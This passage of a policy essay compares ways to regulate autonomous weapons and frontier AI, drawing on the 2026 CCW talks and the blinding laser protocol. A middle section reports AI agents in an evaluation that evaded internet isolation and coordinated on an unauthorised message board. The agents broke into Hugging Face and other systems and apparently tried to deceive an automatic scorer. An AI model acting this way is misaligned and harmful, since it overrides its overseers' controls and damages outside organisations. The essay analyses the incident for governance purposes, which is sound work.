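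A weapon's capabilities therefore determine whether the GGE's text covers it, but the text mainly limits how the weapon is used. A navy may keep its automatic gun and switch it on at sea. The owner of the loitering munition may build and store any number of them, but should not release one over a town if it cannot foresee what the munition will hit. The update to the drone breaches nothing by itself, although the first attack afterwards might. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 also left stockpiles unrestricted, but it was a binding treaty. The GGE's text is non-binding, as Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports.

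### What states wanted

Russia has been the most direct opponent of new law. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a preparatory meeting, held after the GGE had finished, at which Russia said it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions. Russia claimed that LAWS have large advantages and could reduce the harm that IHL exists to prevent. It accepted that humans must control such weapons but wanted each state to choose how. It also insisted that the CCW was the right forum and that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive.

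The United States was more accommodating in the meeting. Its delegate told the group on 3 September that the draft dealt well with the need to prohibit some systems and regulate others. He said the remaining work was to state the law accurately, since the states in the group were parties to different treaties. Outside the meeting, the American position looked closer to Russia's. Reuters reported that both countries favoured national guidelines over binding international rules, and that the United States had sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement over these weapons.

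Turkey joined the consensus but rejected the purpose that most supporters saw in it. It said the group's work should be neither a step towards nor the basis for a legally binding instrument. In its view, the references to human control created no standard beyond existing IHL and did not require constant direct control at every phase. It added that the report should not affect legitimate research, development and industrial activity.

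In a working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) recommended much more than the group's text contained. It proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly", which combines a purpose-based rule with a use-based one. It also proposed limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks. This would exclude a farmhouse, which becomes a military objective only if soldiers use it, something a sensor may have trouble detecting.

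By early September, 76 states wanted to move to negotiations on a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch, and 70 of them were among the 128 parties to the CCW. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes to the text, some of them fundamental. It still wanted negotiations to be based on the agreed elements, and argued that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing.

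### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November for the seventh of their five-yearly Review Conferences. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument, but the proposal did not gain consensus. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents.

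Early on 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise that gives a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the CCW, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The mandate says "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", as the conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. He expected the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit under IHL and which they can only regulate.

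Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. It pointed to an October 2026 resolution of the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, in which 163 states had called for negotiating an instrument.

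### Was the definition really the obstacle?

Campaigners explain the slow progress more simply. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), one of the organisation's directors blames years of stalemate largely on states "weaponizing the consensus-based decision-making". On this view, a few military powers want the weapons and can block any rule because the CCW works by consensus, so disagreement over what "autonomous" means is not the main obstacle.

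The order of events in 2026 supports the view that definition is not the main obstacle to a treaty. The group settled on a characterisation in September, but in November the parties still could not agree to negotiate a treaty. By then they were disputing the verb in the mandate. Russia argues against new rules on the grounds that existing law is sufficient and the weapons are useful, not that the weapons are hard to define. Several states that want a treaty were willing to begin with an imperfect text. Ireland thought it futile to seek a watertight characterisation before negotiations, and Bangladesh said it was not looking for perfection. Bangladesh also remarked that arms control is seldom an act of goodwill, because states give up weapons when doing so serves their security.

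Some evidence points the other way. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, listed the definition of LAWS and the means of ensuring human control among the main disagreements only a year before the group finished. The agreement of September 2026 also required little of states. The characterisation is not binding and allows for later changes and exemptions, and Turkey accepted it as merely descriptive. If a ban on possession depended on the same wording, states would probably dispute it again, starting with missile defence.

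Military interest and the problem of definition are also harder to separate as explanations than the campaigners suggest. Czechia understood the characterisation but was worried because it covered defences that protect cities as well as troops. Many useful systems share autonomy as a function, so any description of it includes weapons that governments already depend on, which gives more of them a reason to object. Some of the military interest therefore results from the problem of definition.

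Opposition from military powers and the requirement for consensus explain the lack of a treaty on autonomous weapons better than the difficulty of defining them does. The states that want a treaty could probably agree on a characterisation fairly quickly in a forum that decides by majority, although the treaty would not bind the United States or Russia unless they chose to join. An agreed rule would still be hard to enforce, because a software update can change how autonomous a weapon is. A party could keep a fleet of drones that require human approval to attack, and wait until it went to war to install an update that removes the requirement.

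## Does the autonomous weapons experience favour use-based rules for AI?

The text on autonomous weapons that governments finished in September 2026 describes a capability but places most of its limits on use. General-purpose AI raises a similar difficulty on a larger scale, so the same solution might seem to fit. The argument that it does has five steps:

1. Autonomy in weapons is a software function that harmless systems share.
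2. Governments cannot ban a shared function without also banning harmless systems.
3. The rules that proved workable therefore fell on use.
4. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are even more general.
5. International rules on frontier models should therefore be use-based.

Most of this is true, but the exceptions weaken the conclusion.

### Shared functions and the cost of banning them

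Farm drones and missiles can share much of their software (premise 1), but the governments' text covers only systems that choose and attack targets by themselves, which no farm drone does. A critic could say that the drafters had already separated weapons from harmless machines. A defender can reply that the text also covers the automatic guns that governments consider necessary to protect warships from missiles. The premise therefore holds if it is about systems that governments want to keep, whether or not they are harmless.

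A complete ban on a shared function would also ban harmless systems, as premise 2 claims, but governments have other options, such as export controls like those on large rockets. Lawmakers may also decide that a technology's harm outweighs its benefits. Wang and colleagues mention facial recognition, which some American states and cities have banned despite its possible security benefits.

The defender can also reasonably reply that those American laws mainly restrict what public authorities do with facial recognition, so they are closer to use-based rules than to a ban on the technology. Facial recognition is also a single function, whereas a government that bans a frontier model because it is good at attacking software also loses the model's use in mathematics and record-keeping. A government can still ban a shared function, but it loses more when more uses depend on that function.

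### Why the limits fell on use

The record only partly supports the claim that the limits apply to use because autonomy is a shared function (premise 3). In September the chair deleted the paragraph on manufacture and stockpiling. That paragraph would not have covered any weapon with a lawful use or any harmless system, so shared functions cannot explain why it failed.

It is also too early to call the resulting rules workable. They are non-binding and only a few months old, and some expert organisations want stricter rules. After the Review Conference in November, the ICRC repeated its call for prohibitions on some types of weapon. Anews reported that the ICRC also wanted limits on the development and use of other autonomous weapons.

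A defender can reply that a treaty needs the consent of the states it binds, so a rule that the major military powers reject is unworkable, however well drafted. This is a serious point, but if so, the weapons talks show what governments were willing to accept for weapons they wanted, and governments may see frontier models differently. A government that is happy to own autonomous drones may still fear a model that any criminal group could use against its banks.

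### More general, but with fewer makers

The evidence for premise 4, that frontier models are more general than autonomy, is much stronger. Wang and colleagues examine what happens when lawmakers apply regulatory tools designed for task-specific AI, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or vets tenants, to general-purpose models. The task-specific systems all help someone make a decision about a person and raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency, so one set of duties can cover them. A general-purpose model can do this work too, but it can also write children's stories, draft legal documents and generate code. The stories may be unsuitable for children, the documents may contain invented facts, and the code may have security holes. A rule written for the model has to ignore these differences, and Wang and colleagues call such rules "broad in scope, but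 shallow in substance".

General-purpose models are also harder to test. An auditor can check a credit-scoring system against borrowers whose records the developer held back from training. The test has a clear target and covers everything the system does, and another auditor can repeat it. A general-purpose model has no single task, so testers measure broad abilities such as reasoning. The results are often a poor guide to how the model will perform a particular task after a customer has adapted it.

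Wang and colleagues also find two legal differences. General-purpose models raise questions about copyright, defamation and weapons proliferation that a credit-scoring system rarely raises, and each field has its own law and experts. Responsibility also spreads across the companies that build, adapt and sell a model. Courts are generally reluctant to hold the maker of a general-purpose product liable for a customer's crime, which is why telephone makers are not liable for crimes planned by phone. Once a second company has fine-tuned a model, a court may be unable to separate that company's contribution from the original developer's.

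But frontier models are easier to regulate than autonomy in one respect, because their developers are easier to identify. Many engineers could build a simple autonomous weapon, whereas *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts only five to ten American firms that build frontier systems. A regulator may therefore know exactly who is making frontier models even if it struggles to describe what is dangerous about them.

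A defender of use-based rules can reply that such a lead seldom lasts. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that computed for longer before answering, which improved its answers. The following July, Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote that basically every other frontier company had copied the approach, including DeepSeek in China. Rules for a few developers may therefore only delay the spread of a dangerous ability, although a delay would give hospitals and banks time to repair their software.

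### What a rule on use would miss

The final step of the argument, from generality to use-based rules, has a weakness. If a model has too many uses for a government to ban it, it probably also has too many for a government to list all the harmful ones. Opponents of use-based rules start from this point and add that an AI system can cause harm even when nobody has put it to a forbidden use, and that a rule people can break only by using a system may come too late if the damage is permanent.

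A drafter can avoid an endless list of prohibited uses by forbidding the harm itself, as a law against murder does without listing weapons. Wang and colleagues favour rules of this sort, which cover activities and consequences, partly because developers can design around a technical definition. They cite European law on genetically modified crops, which covers plants altered by a particular laboratory technique. Seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may carry comparable or greater risks. A rule about the design of AI models could likewise push developers towards designs that fall outside the rule but are no safer.

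Forbidding a harm, however, does not ensure that the law applies early enough to prevent it. The 2025 post *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* criticises proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, by defining it as whatever could cause human extinction. Such a rule would take effect only after the extinction, and "extinction leaves no survivors to enforce it". The post calls for lawmakers to set precise thresholds for earlier warning signs, such as a system's ability to copy itself without help.

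It cites nuclear agreements as the model, with figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The comparison is loose because nuclear inspectors use the 8 kilograms to plan their checks, and a state may lawfully hold far more under inspection. There is also no agreed way to measure a model's ability to copy itself, as there is for a quantity of plutonium. The point about timing holds without the comparison.

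Use-based rules can also allow governments to act early without regulating the model. Wang and colleagues describe the "risk chain" behind a biological attack, in which someone must move from intention to design, then obtain materials, grow a pathogen and release it. A government can screen sales of biological materials and license laboratories, whatever AI the attacker used for the design. This works as long as the attacker needs something physical that few suppliers sell. It offers little protection against cyberattacks, which may require only software.

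Wang and colleagues would make an exception and accept a technical trigger if rules on use were demonstrably impractical, the risk was severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweighed the harm. They suggest that catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics or a loss of control over advanced AI, could justify such a trigger. They therefore differ from those who would regulate models mostly over how often such cases arise.

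### The intrusion into Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows how AI can cause harm without an obvious forbidden use. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, running them as agents, copies that each work through a long task by themselves. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took a limited amount of private data. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network. An unreleased research model did most of this, and OpenAI had deliberately given the models fewer safeguards than its public products have.

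OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the attack. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, they found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce the answers to their test, which news reports had said they were looking for, and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI added that its scorer didn't run the check the agents were trying to get around, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

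OpenAI's account describes the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed", and the company was slow to notice them. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that the attackers were its own agents, despite earlier warning signs. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about the board, but the staff on duty decided not to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

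### Which kind of rule did it break?

A rule that forbids people to break into computers with AI would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face hack, because no person broke in. As Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers those who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation, and its drafters had human beings in mind. If an employee had broken in to cheat on a company exercise, OpenAI would have been liable even if it had hired and trained him carefully, but the law does not treat an AI agent as an employee. One agent's written reasoning did describe the attack as "arguably unauthorized", but a court would still have to decide whether software can have an intention. Matthew Tokson, a law professor quoted in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack,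 who is legally responsible?*, doubts that courts are ready to decide that it can.

Some lawyers read the statute more broadly. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) points to a recklessness provision that might apply to a company that disables safeguards and leaves a system connected to the internet. But the provision concerns people who recklessly cause damage after intentionally gaining access, so the problem of intention remains. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reported at the end of September that someone had sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks. The suit may settle some of these questions for American law.

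An international ban on use would have fit the case even less well. A state is not normally responsible for what a private company does on its own account, so the United States would not have broken a promise never to attack with AI. The treaty would have had to require states to prevent such acts by others, as the Environmental Modification Convention does. Even then, lawyers would have argued over whether an unintended intrusion was forbidden.

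OpenAI would have passed a test of purpose, because it ran the evaluation to learn what its models could do and which safeguards they needed, and almost any treaty would permit that. A capability-based export rule would not have applied, because OpenAI did not transfer the research model to anyone.

A capability-based duty to isolate dangerous models would have fitted the facts better. But if the duty began only once a test had shown a dangerous ability, it would have begun too late, because OpenAI was running the evaluation to measure the models' ability. It would also have missed the first unauthorised message board, which appeared in May while OpenAI was still training new models.

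The incident looks most like a breach of a development rule that requires developers to isolate models during training and testing, monitor them and stop when something goes wrong. Such a rule would have applied directly. Whether OpenAI broke it would depend on the standard of care, and the alert in June would have been the obvious place to start assessing that. A cap on the size of training runs would probably have made no difference. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has released, so a cap that allowed one would probably have allowed the other.

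Supporters of use-based rules can fairly object that running an evaluation is itself a use. On this view, OpenAI used a model to attack software under unsafe conditions, and a use-based rule could reasonably forbid those conditions. But such a rule would in practice regulate development, because it would apply inside a laboratory before anyone outside has the model, and would require inspectors to look at what developers do there.

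Weil proposes liability without proof of fault, like the rule that people who keep wild animals must pay for any injury, however careful they were. This would cover the intrusion without a list of uses, a threshold or a debate about intention. The threat of a large bill might also make developers more careful. Liability would work less well for a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns.

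The talks on autonomous weapons therefore give a good reason not to base a ban on a shared software function. They give much weaker support for relying on use alone, because a weapon that meets the agreed description normally has a commander who decides to use it, and nobody made that decision in the Hugging Face incident. According to Mondaq, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests, and Anthropic found that its models had also entered the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed.

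### Applications, models or developers

American lawmakers argued over much the same choice in 2024, when California's legislature passed a bill called SB 1047. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, the final version covered models that took more than 10^26 mathematical operations to train and cost at least $100 million in computing. Developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

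Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, opposed the bill because he thought safety depends on the application. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can drive a blender or a guided bomb. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that making developers liable for what others built with their models would stop progress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. However, he did not want to wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI.

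Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that the development of frontier models should be regulated, on the grounds that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators and possibly licences. Wang and colleagues say that remedies after the event may be inadequate for catastrophic or irreversible harm, citing 2023 testimony to the US Senate by Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*.

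Others now go much further. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to restrict dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually to halt frontier work until it is safe to resume. They admit this would be difficult and would delay the benefits of AI. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, is sceptical of global controls. He thinks governments can and already do regulate applications at home, but that worldwide limits on frontier development face a serious verification problem.

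Ball and Ramakrishnan reject both models and uses as the main target. They argue that rules on use can be as burdensome as rules on models, because businesses that fear the paperwork will adopt less AI. Thresholds for models go out of date quickly. The small version of o1, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly took too little computing power to train for SB 1047 to cover it. They also ask what should happen if a covered model discovers a better design and the developer uses that design to train a much cheaper model that falls below the threshold.

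Ball and Ramakrishnan would mainly regulate the company, with a smaller role for rules on models and uses. The company-level rules would apply once a developer's yearly spending on AI research or computing power passed a certain amount, and they would cover its work as a whole. American law often treats banks and insurers this way, since their products change too fast for a fixed list. A regulator could ask, for example, how the company protects its research secrets or watches for sabotage by its own staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the exact duties open.

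The Hugging Face incident partly supports this approach. The research model was unreleased, and the failures were largely in the company's procedures. Staff let the evaluation continue after an alert, and the leaders who handled the problem in July did not know how far the agents had been communicating. A rule for the company would have covered all of this, and regulators would not have had to determine first whether the model crossed a threshold.

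American policy already mixes approaches. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from an advocacy group, reports that three states have safety laws for frontier developers and claims that the federal government regularly blocks releases of frontier models without specifying its criteria. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, the executive branch is also considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer.

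A treaty could adopt a similar trigger by obliging each party to supervise any developer in its territory that spends more than an agreed amount. A spending threshold would be easier to negotiate than a definition of dangerous software, and most of the money is in a few countries. But the treaty would rely on governments to supervise companies they may also see as national assets. It would be weakest where a government runs the laboratory, because the government would be supervising itself. Like a cap on training, it would also not cover a small group that cheaply adapts a finished model for an attack.

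## The ban on blinding laser weapons

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons often point to an earlier success in the same forum. On 13 October 1995, at their first Review Conference, in Vienna, the CCW's parties adopted a fourth protocol, which bans laser weapons made to blind people permanently. No army had yet used one in battle. A laser that can blind is still lawful if its makers designed it for something else, so the protocol is not the model for banning a dangerous ability in an AI system that it may seem to be.

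### What the four articles cover

Article 1 of the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. The ban covers weapons designed to blind the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. It also bars parties from transferring such weapons to any state or non-state entity. The article does not prohibit parties from developing, producing or stockpiling them.

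Doswald-Beck's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996), a history by an ICRC lawyer who took part in the negotiations, explains why the protocol does not ban production. Ten states wanted it to, but four objected that a ban would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. Austria was more successful in seeking a ban on transfer, arguing that a party could otherwise pass the weapons to a state outside the treaty that might well use them.

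The delegates also disagreed about the word "specifically". The Americans, whose government had supplied the phrase, took it to cover a weapon even if blinding was only one of its functions. The French thought it meant "exclusively", and the British preferred "primarily". At the ICRC's urging, the delegates wrote the American reading into the text. The resulting wording is broader than "specially designed" in the MTCR, the missile export regime, where the term covers only equipment with no other use.

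Article 2 covers lasers that armies use for other purposes, such as measuring the distance to a target. Parties must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid blinding people permanently with any laser system, and must train their forces accordingly. An earlier draft prohibited soldiers from any use of blinding beams against eyesight. Britain and the United States feared that a soldier who blinded someone by accident would face a war crimes charge, so the final text places the duty on the state.

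Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use, including the use of lasers against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could reasonably call the injury incidental when a laser is aimed at binoculars, because the beam leaves the binoculars intact and blinds whoever is looking through them. A beam aimed at a camera, by contrast, may hit a person standing nearby only by chance.

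Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, and defines serious disability as visual acuity below 20/200 on the Snellen scale. A person below that level cannot see at 20 feet what a normally sighted person sees at 200. An eye specialist brought to Vienna by the ICRC told delegates that acuity was the wrong measure, because it mostly reflects blurring of the kind that cataracts cause, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. Several delegations still insisted on a figure so that they could establish violations, and one added that its weapons designers also needed it. They chose the Snellen scale because it was the only one with international recognition.

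The ban therefore covers weapons based on what they were designed to do, and defines blindness by the effect on the victim. It prohibits using or transferring these weapons. A true capability-based rule would have set a technical limit, such as a maximum beam power, but no delegation proposed one, and the ICRC thought a technical description would be extremely difficult to write. The ICRC had originally wanted a use-based rule, "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited", which would have applied to any device, but several governments were uncomfortable with a ban that did not name a type of weapon.

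### How the United States came round

Sweden and Switzerland first raised the subject in 1986, at an international conference of the Red Cross. They proposed a resolution declaring it illegal to use laser weapons against people. A few states that were interested in such weapons opposed it, and most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction.

The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. At one, the experts compared blindness with other battle injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. The experts at the last meeting disagreed about whether existing law prohibited blinding, but the great majority wanted a specific rule and suggested a new CCW protocol. Sweden had to press hard to have a protocol considered at a Review Conference that most governments wanted to devote to landmines.

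In January 1995 the United States was the only country at the final preparatory meeting to oppose the protocol outright. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* quotes the US delegate, Michael Matheson, as saying that the difficulties for legitimate battlefield lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits to be gained". Under the consensus rule, the US objection could have stopped the protocol.

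The American government changed its position within eight months. In May, Human Rights Watch published a report on American laser programmes. The report, press coverage and contacts from the ICRC prompted a high-level study inside the Department of Defense. Three members of Congress had already written to President Clinton and his secretaries of state and defence, and 51 members signed another letter in July. On 1 September the defence secretary, William Perry, announced that his department prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations. Perry's wording became the core of Article 1 a few weeks later. The United States had largely written the rule it accepted, and the rule did not restrict its rangefinders and targeting lasers.

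### Two weapons that were nearly ready

Two portable lasers were close to manufacture and sale in 1995. The Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia. Its sales leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers as a major application, which would have been strong evidence of its purpose. The other was the American Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which fitted on an M16 rifle. Its stated purpose was to detect and jam enemy optical equipment, but it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck believes news of these weapons helped the negotiations, because many ministries had assumed nobody would build such weapons for years.

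The US Army received orders to stop the LCMS programme on 5 October 1995, eight days before the conference adopted the protocol. The department said it wanted to lead by "swearing off" lasers intended to blind people. Stopping the programme went further than the protocol required, since the exemption for lasers used against optics arguably covered the LCMS. Doswald-Beck could report only "indications" that Norinco had withdrawn its laser from the market.

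The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998. The United Nations' official status list, *Protocole additionnel à la Convention sur l'interdiction ou la limitation de l'emploi*, shows 111 parties. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* gives the same total, against 128 for the CCW as a whole. China joined the protocol in 1998, Russia in 1999 and the United States in January 2009. South Korea belongs to the CCW but has not accepted this protocol, and North Korea and Iran are outside the CCW.

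Compliance seems to have been very good. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, published with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic in November 2015, even claimed that nobody had ever produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict. But the protocol has no procedure for checking compliance, so the evidence is largely the absence of known violations. Austria had proposed requiring parties to consult one another about compliance, but the negotiators ran out of time to consider it. In November 2026, procedural disagreements prevented the CCW's Review Conference from examining how parties were implementing the convention, Anews reported.

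### Dazzlers and lasers against drones

Dazzlers, which blind a person only temporarily, are lawful because their designers do not intend permanent harm. American forces used them in Iraq. Dazzlers differ little physically from blinding weapons because, as Doswald-Beck points out, any laser that blinds temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. The operator's choice of range can therefore determine whether the victim recovers, which makes the duty to take precautions more important than the ban itself.

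Rifle-mounted lasers have also returned, as weapons against drones. New Atlas' *New laser weapon turns infantry into drone killers* describes a 1-to-10-watt prototype from the company Lyocon that can dazzle or destroy a drone's sensors up to 500 metres away. Nobody is looking through the drone's lens, so this use fits the exemption for optical equipment much better than an attack on binoculars would. A soldier who turned the same device on a person's eyes would be misusing a lawful weapon, and Article 1 does not explicitly address such misuse.

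Most laser incidents now happen away from battlefields. People in the United States reported more than 10,000 laser strikes on aircraft in 2025, according to *Robins AFB laser-focused on aircrew eye protection*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service. Some strikes cause permanent eye damage. American law addresses these strikes by punishing the use, and pointing a laser at an aircraft can bring five years in prison. The Air Force also issues protective eyewear. A ban on weapons designed to blind would not help against someone who misuses an ordinary laser.

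### Is the protocol a good precedent?

Human Rights Watch urged the CCW's parties to ban fully autonomous weapons as they had banned blinding lasers. It argued that both kinds of weapon offended the public conscience, threatened civilians, would spread easily, raised doubts about what existing law allowed, and used technology with legitimate applications. Governments had worried in 1995 about losing useful lasers, but armies went on improving laser guidance after the ban, and surgeons now routinely use lasers to correct eyesight. Like the laser ban, the rule Human Rights Watch proposed for autonomy was based on purpose. It would forbid only research "directed at technology that can be used exclusively for fully autonomous weapons" or explicitly intended for them.

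Two weeks later, the law professor Rebecca Crootof disagreed in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), arguing that states had given up blinding lasers easily because they lost little. They knew exactly what the weapon did and could often achieve the same result with a dazzler. They could also keep lasers intended to kill, a distinction she called "morally bizarre" but explainable. Autonomous weapons, she wrote, were by contrast already in use and could do things that no soldier could.

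Human Rights Watch had acknowledged part of this, accepting that blinding lasers were a single type of weapon that would not have transformed warfare, whereas autonomy covered a broad class that might. It concluded that a ban on autonomous weapons was all the more pressing. Crootof answered that a pressing need does not make governments more willing to accept a ban. Events have mostly supported her. Eleven years later, the CCW's parties have agreed to develop an instrument but have not agreed to make it binding. *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, a later paper by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, conceded that "no single source constitutes a model response". Still, the American reversal of 1995 shows that a government's refusal may not be final.

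### Crootof's conditions applied to AI

Crootof combined her own research with a similar study by Sean Watts to identify twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. Her list can also be tried on a treaty to ban general-purpose models that are very good at breaking into computers.

| Condition | Blinding lasers in 1995 | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon is ineffective | No, but other weapons could do its job | No, some can find and exploit unknown flaws |
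| Other means achieve a similar aim | Yes, such as dazzlers | Partly, since skilled people can do some of the work |
| Its effects are familiar and well understood | Yes | No, new abilities emerge even after release |
| Law already regulates it or something similar | Partly, through general rules on suffering | Partly, for example in the EU |
| It is unlikely to disrupt society or warfare | Yes | No |
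| Armed forces have not yet integrated it | Largely | Doubtful, and civilian use is already wide |
| It causes needless injury | Yes | Depends on the use |
| It is inherently indiscriminate | No | No |
| It alarms the public | Yes, after a campaign | Increasingly |
| States are committed to regulating it | Yes, by late 1995 | Not to a binding ban |
| The ban is clear and narrow | Yes | Only if it covers purpose-built models |
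| Others can identify violations | Partly, because injuries are visible but intent is not | Rarely |

The list is only a rough guide, and blinding lasers were banned without meeting every condition on it. The availability of substitutes probably matters most for AI. An army without blinding lasers still has dazzlers and rifles, but a government that gives up a model because it can attack software also loses the model's help in repairing software. The nearest equivalent to a dazzler is a model with filters that let it find a flaw but block it from writing the attack. This substitute works only while the developer keeps control of the model's weights.

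A model trained solely to extort money from hospitals would fit the listed conditions much better. A ban would be narrow, criminals have other methods, and hardly any government would defend such a model. But criminals are not parties to treaties, and a government that wanted the same ability could get it from a general-purpose model.

### "Specifically designed" in an AI treaty

A drafter could adapt Article 1 to prohibit using or transferring AI models specifically designed to break into computers without the owner's permission, whether that is their only function or one of several.

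This wording works well against a developer who trains a small model on records of past break-ins and rewards it for each new break-in. The model's training data, reward and advertising would all be evidence of its purpose, much as Norinco's leaflet was. Because the clause covers models with several functions, the developer could not avoid it by also teaching the model to write recipes.

The same wording fails for the flaw-finding model that a hospital's engineer uses for repairs. Its developer may have trained it only to predict text and write good code, and the ability to attack came with the rest. Nobody designed that ability in, so the clause would not apply, however dangerous the model was. A developer that had deliberately trained the model to find flaws could truthfully reply that it meant to help defenders. (The drafters of the 2026 text on autonomous weapons chose not to make design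 purpose the test for similar reasons.)

The phrase "as one of several" does not solve this problem. The list of a laser's combat functions fits on a single page, but no such list exists for a general-purpose model. If "function" means anything the model can do, the clause becomes a capability-based rule and bans the engineer's repair tool. If it means only what the developer intended, the clause covers almost nothing a reputable company would release.

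A harder case is a developer that tests a model during training, sees it getting better at cyberattacks, and continues because the same training also makes it a better programmer. The developer foresees the ability without aiming for it. Sweden's 1994 draft on lasers addressed a similar situation by prohibiting the use of beams with the "intention or expected result" of seriously damaging eyesight. An AI rule with similar wording would cover abilities that the developer had foreseen, and the developer's test records would be evidence of what it foresaw. But such a rule would give developers a reason to test less. It might also soon cover every frontier model, because developers generally expect each new one to be better at programming and therefore at cyberattacks.

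Article 2 may be the more useful part of the protocol to copy, because its duty to take feasible precautions applies whatever the laser was designed for. Article 2 covers lasers that states employ, so an AI version would have to require states to impose the duty on companies. That version could have applied to the intrusion into Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out although nobody had designed or directed them to. OpenAI might have invoked an equivalent of Article 3 and called the intrusion an incidental effect of a legitimate test, so the drafters would have to make that exemption conditional on taking the precautions.

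They would also have to decide how to judge precautions in hindsight. When the United States joined the laser protocol, it recorded its understanding that a decision under Article 2 should be judged only on the information reasonably available at the time. Under that standard, nobody could blame OpenAI for failing to act on facts it could not reasonably have known, but it would still have to explain why its staff let the evaluation continue after the alert in June.

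## Rules based on purpose: chemical and biological weapons and hacking tools

The laser protocol's phrase "specifically designed" does not cover a general-purpose AI model whose developer never intended it to have the dangerous ability. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons rely mainly on the purpose for which someone makes or keeps a substance, a test lawyers call the general purpose criterion. It bans a broad category, such as toxic chemicals, except for what people intend for permitted purposes. Industry uses toxic chemicals widely, yet governments banned chemical weapons without closing factories, so the criterion looks like a natural model for a rule on AI.

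### The definition in the two conventions

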